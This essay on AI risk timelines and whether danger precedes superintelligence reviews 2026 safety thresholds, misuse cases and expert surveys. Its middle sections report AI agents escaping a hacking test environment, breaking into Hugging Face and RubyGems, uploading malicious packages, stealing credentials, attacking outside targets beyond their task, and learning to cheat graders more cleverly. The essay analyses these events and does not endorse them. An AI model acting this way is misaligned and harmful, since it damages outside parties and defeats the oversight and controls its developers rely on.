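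Gates was answering a Reddit question about humanity's survival, so he was mainly talking about lasting loss of control. A bank hack doesn't prove him wrong about that, but it makes his timetable a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous in other ways.

### What the safety thresholds mean

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings also cover cybersecurity, and Anthropic has its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

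| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | Remove an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex in February, as a precaution |
| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal | OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached it |
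| Anthropic: CB-2 | Substantially help people create new chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Anthropic judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it |

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in just under seven months. The company released a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities. As with the self-improvement rating, OpenAI rated its own model, and it can also use a high rating to advertise how strong the model is.

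Anthropic's finding is less reassuring than it looks in the table. The company also said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons, so a model can stay below it and still help someone make a known weapon.

These ratings describe what a model can do when asked, so they are mainly evidence about misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found behaviour closer to unauthorised action. In its simulations, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, without being asked to, by tampering with software the targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, and no real company was at risk, so the figures don't show how often the public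 version would do this. The difference between the models is more worrying than either figure, because the more capable one went beyond its task almost five times as often.

A model can reach all of these levels without being good at everything. Astra got its Critical rating while it still had trouble with research debugging.

### Misuse so far

Criminals have already carried out attacks using models weaker than superintelligence. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a 26-year-old who allegedly hacked several South Korean banks with an open-source AI tool and Claude Code. Another group used models from three companies to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. Security staff called October 2026 "Black October" because AI was finding flaws faster than many staff could fix them.

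None of these attacks has brought down a major institution. Biological attacks remain harder because they also require a laboratory and some expertise. But misuse has become a concern before superintelligence, as Gates now says.

Big Technology also relays a report that armed American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because the military had acted on a chatbot's inaccurate output. People trusted a wrong answer, without anyone misusing the chatbot or the chatbot pursuing goals of its own. This kind of danger doesn't require a very capable AI, and a better chatbot might have avoided it.

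### The Hugging Face attack and the disclosures that followed

The best-documented unauthorised action took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment for measuring their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

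OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania reports that the two groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test would grade them. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got past its restrictions, the company halted training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

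The Nation's opinion piece *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* also counts four companies hacked by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Security researchers have also reported attacks on more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI has not confirmed these.

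The companies had strong reasons to keep these incidents quiet, so there is little doubt that the ones they admitted to took place, but people disagree about what they mean.

### Security failure or warning sign

Many security professionals think the companies neglected basic precautions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, agrees that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the incident is much stronger evidence that one company was careless than that people are losing the ability to control AI.

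In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags. Such tests destroy many dummies but are weak evidence of how dangerous the finished car is. The comparison is fair for the UK simulations, where the testers had switched off the filters on purpose. It works less well for the Hugging Face incident, in which the AI left its test environment and harmed an outside party.

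*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may well be right, but an agent doesn't need volition to be hard to control. Training that rewards high scores can teach it to break rules whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. The article also accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

The agents' skill was also narrow, since hacking is mostly programming, where AI is strongest. To escape control for good, AI systems would have to do more than break in. They would have to keep computers running, obtain money, persuade or deceive people for months, and survive a determined attempt to shut them down. The July attack lasted only three days, and the agents left tens of thousands of messages recording what they had done.

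Paul Christiano, who helped invent a method for training language models on human judgments and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks these differences are smaller than they look. In September, Chivers (2026) quoted him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In his November lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

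Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation. Nobody can measure that percentage, and the remaining part may be by far the hardest. But she also expects future groups of agents to cover their tracks better. Christiano supports this by noting that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A future attack may therefore not leave behind the kind of messages that made the July attack easy to reconstruct.

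The security explanation is also less reassuring than it seems. If a leading company failed to use good methods that already existed, better methods alone won't prevent the next incident. AI as Normal Technology recognises this and argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do. It also argues that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem that needs investment in research, usable tools and changes inside the companies.

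The 2026 incidents show that AI agents don't need to be superintelligent to take unauthorised action. They are much weaker evidence about lasting loss of control, because although the agents pursued a forbidden goal together and hid it, people could still stop them.

### Losing control before superintelligence

Christiano's account of how people might lose control involves very capable AI. He expects AI research to speed up within a year or two and thinks this could soon produce billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Agents that capable would meet most definitions of superintelligence. He warns that an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. Christiano therefore disagrees with Gates's 2015 answer much more about the date than about what would make AI dangerous. If the takeoff is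 short, superintelligence could arrive in the 2020s and bring the danger with it.

People might also give up control without any takeover. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the AI risk organisation Evitable, says that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument for how this could become permanent. Governments and companies currently need people's work and consent, so people can influence them through strikes, customers' choices and votes. If AI can replace those people, they lose that influence.

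This would make Gates's job phase dangerous even without superintelligence, because a government that no longer needed its people's work or taxes could ignore them. But the process would probably take a long time, since AI has removed at most about 1 percent of American jobs so far and firms adopt it slowly. Voters would have more warning than in a sudden takeover, and those who saw the change coming could use their power to reverse it, though they would have to act while their work still mattered.

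### How early the work has to start

Even if Gates was right about everything in 2015, and lasting loss of control is decades away, work on preventing it might still be urgent. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that the right time to worry about a danger depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act.

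The argument amounts to a subtraction:

latest start = (date of the danger) − (time needed for a solution)

If Gates's few decades are counted from 2025, the danger arrives between 2045 and 2065. If a solution takes thirty years, work on it would have to start between 2015 and 2035.

With an uncertain date, the latest start also depends on how large a chance of being late people will accept. In one half of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years and a 50 percent chance within 20. Assume that the danger begins with HLMI and that a solution takes 15 years:

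| Acceptable chance that the danger comes first | Date of the danger | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2043 | 2028 |
| 10% | 2028 | 2013 |

If the danger instead begins ten years after HLMI, both starting dates move ten years later. The choice between a 50 and a 10 percent chance of being too late matters more than that shift, and few people would accept a 50 percent chance when the catastrophe would be permanent. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to start earlier, although people often treat it as a reason to wait.

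Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known opposing view in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars without working out what people would breathe there.

Concern about overpopulation on Mars can wait, because the problem would build up over generations, after many visible steps, and settlers could ease it at any time by bringing in fewer people. Whether concern about AI can also wait depends on the speed of the takeoff. If human-level AI took thirty years to become superintelligent, developers could study each generation of systems and correct mistakes before building the next. If it took one year, they would have to do most of the preparation before the takeoff began.

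Ng's comparison also contains a better argument than the one about distance. It is hard to solve a technology's problems before anyone knows what the technology will look like. Russell's asteroid has a known path and obeys known physics, whereas safety researchers in 2015 could not have known that the most capable AI ten years later would be language models acting as agents. Some of their work has little to do with today's systems.

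Some early work did prove useful. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, several years before it helped make ChatGPT possible. The method helps make models follow instructions, but it also helped create the commercial race that now worries Christiano. It has not solved the problem of models that cheat and lie to get high scores, and Christiano says nobody can yet rely on any of the available remedies.

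Ng's argument about the unknown technology was much weaker by 2026, because researchers could now study the agents that attacked Hugging Face. These researchers may still be preparing for the wrong system if superintelligence needs a new method, as about 70 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll believed, but better control of today's agents would be useful even then.

A practical weakness of Russell's argument is that an early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives pandemics as an example. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009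 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Even since Covid, countries have funded only a fraction of what is needed.

The time needed for a solution therefore has to include the years that governments spend ignoring the problem. According to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Yoshua Bengio has said that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI.

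AI as Normal Technology uses the pandemic example even though it considers warnings of human extinction from AI sincere but wrong. It views AI as amplifying existing dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and wants societies to prepare for them now. People can therefore disagree completely about superintelligence and still agree that some preparation should not wait for it.

### What AI researchers say about the risk

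AI Impacts asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for 2023. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, from December 2024, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

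The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent even if few respondents change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If just over 1 percent of them had answered below 10 percent instead, the pooled median would have fallen below 10 percent.

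In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, because a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. This disagreement is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as an established figure, but it doesn't justify ignoring the danger, since half of these researchers gave odds that nobody would accept for a flight.

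Some researchers object to the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that framing questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. He read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. If others like him did the same, the published figures are too high. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Both results can be right, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about something more likely.

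The AI Impacts respondents worried more about misuse, which could happen before superintelligence, than about very powerful AI with badly set goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, about 70 percent about dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 percent about badly set goals. While 72 percent wanted more safety research, equal shares of respondents, 34 percent each, would feel most optimistic with faster and with slower global progress.

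The extinction question gives no date, so it cannot show whether researchers expect the danger before or after superintelligence. A Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025 is more useful here because it covers only the years from 2025 to 2030. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI and estimated the chance of a catastrophe both if nobody took further precautions and if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts.

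| Risk | No further precautions | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals people did not intend | about 17% | 9% |

Weapons and cyberattacks count as misuse, and misaligned AI includes unauthorised action and more serious behaviour. "Dangerous capabilities" include skills such as deception and hacking, whether criminals, the AI system or an accident causes the harm. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes further precautions.

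Those percentages sound more alarming than they are, because the study counted anything above a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society as a catastrophe. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if it caused enough financial damage. The financial threshold is also far lower than the one for deaths. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million, so a million deaths would equal over $13 trillion, more than 130 times the financial threshold. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their definition required around 800 million deaths.

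The risks also overlap, and GlobeNewswire (2026), which carried MIT's announcement, passes on the researchers' warning not to combine them. If 18 separate risks each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 percent

likely. No one in the study claimed anything like that. An AI-designed virus could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and perhaps misaligned AI as well, and it would still be one catastrophe.

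The experts specialise in AI risk and rated only the risks they knew about. People who choose to study a danger tend to think it serious. But the experts answered before the incidents of 2026, which might have raised their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about a much worse event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, it would cause this by 2100.

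Researchers closer to AI development worry about the step towards superintelligence itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Playtech reports that 30.4 percent of respondents in the Cybernews poll found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half nevertheless expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

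The experts in the MIT study thought that practical efforts could remove almost half of the danger from misaligned AI by 2030, which supports starting before superintelligence arrives. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague. One expert may have imagined better security at AI companies and another an international treaty, so we cannot tell from their answers which efforts they expected to help.
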